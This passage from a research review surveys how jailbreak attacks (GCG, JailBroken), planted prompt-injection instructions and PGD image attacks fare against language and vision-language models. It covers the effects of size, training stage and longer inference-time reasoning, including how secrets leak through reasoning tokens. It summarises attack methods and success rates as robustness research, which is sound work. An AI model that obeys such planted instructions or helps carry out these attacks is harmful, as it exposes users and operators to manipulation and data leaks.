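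An attacker can also develop attacks without running the larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG attacks on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and these attacks succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model.

Changes in training affected JailBroken's success rate more than changes in size did. JailBroken succeeded on every request to the Tulu 3 model before any safety training. Its success rate fell to 50% after the model learned from example conversations, then rose to 67% and 90% after two further stages of training. Size cannot explain these differences because all four versions of the model have 8 billion parameters.

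### More computation at inference

Developers can also increase the computation a model uses for each answer without changing its parameters. Reasoning models do this by writing more intermediate steps before their final answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. One test planted a message designed to make the model answer an arithmetic problem incorrectly. In many such tasks, where the right behaviour was unambiguous, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had no adversarial training for these tasks.

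The benefit was less reliable for harmful requests, because attackers could find wordings that did not clearly break the rules. It was also small for adversarial images. McDonald and colleagues report that the attack success rate against a version of o1 that accepts images fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

Smaller open models can also benefit from longer reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The prompt had told the model to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning seems to have helped it comply. Longer reasoning made little difference to how the models handled harmful requests.

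If attackers can read the reasoning, more of it can do harm. Suppose each token has a probability *p* of revealing something it should not, such as a password. The chance that at least one of *L* tokens does so is

$$1-(1-p)^L .$$

With *p* = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues counted unsafe content in the reasoning as a failure, a 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. The practical harm depends on the attacker's aim, because a leaked password is useful wherever it appears, but a planted instruction may have no effect if the model only mentions it while reasoning.

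McDonald and colleagues propose that extra inference computation helps most when a model is already robust. They compared three versions of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, another had a lightly retrained image encoder, and the third had adversarial training throughout. In one experiment, they used PGD with a large budget of 64/255 to change an image and force a wrong answer. They increased the computation by adding a correct description of the object to the prompt and repeating it five times. In another experiment, they used the 200 images designed to fool other models and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives each result without and then with the extra computation.

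| Adversarial training | PGD steps before the attack succeeded | Accuracy on the 200 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2, 7.4 | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| Light | 6.7, 9.2 | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Extensive | 25.4, 63.2 | 62.0%, 73.0% |

The PGD results clearly fit the proposal, although repeating the correct answer in the prompt is quite different from reasoning for longer. The second experiment provides weaker evidence. Only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly, but their gains of 9.5 and 11 points are not much larger than the untrained model's 6.5, and the experiment used only 200 images.

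An experiment on a single reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, is more convincing. The model has about 20 billion parameters and gained little from longer reasoning on the same images. After McDonald and colleagues adversarially retrained only its image encoder, longer reasoning improved its accuracy significantly. Size did not have the same effect. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 0.5 points in the 90-billion-parameter Llama model and by 5 points in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and neither gain was significant at the study's 1% level.

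### Features and behaviour

Most of this research measures only behaviour, meaning how often attacks succeed or how much computation they take. This includes the experiments by Zimmerli and colleagues, Howe and colleagues, Ehghaghi and colleagues, Zaremba and colleagues, and Wu, Xiang and colleagues, as well as the reanalysis by Canale. Where a larger model is more robust, these results cannot show whether it has learned features that people would recognise, whether its features share fewer neurons, or whether there is some other reason.

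McDonald and colleagues came closest to examining features. They used PGD to alter an image of a football so that the LLaVA models would describe it as a cube. The attack on the model without adversarial training added what looked like noise, and the ball stayed round. The attack on the model with extensive adversarial training gave the ball flat sides and corners. When the prompt also described the ball correctly, this attack needed more steps and produced a more convincing cube. Attention maps, which show the parts of the image a model weighted most, were more focused on the ball for the robust model than for the model without adversarial training.

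This agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues found in image classifiers, where large attacks on robust networks often produced recognisable pictures of another class. It suggests that the robust LLaVA model relied on the visible shape of the ball. But the evidence consists of only a few pictures, and McDonald and colleagues chose the models for their differences in training, not in size.
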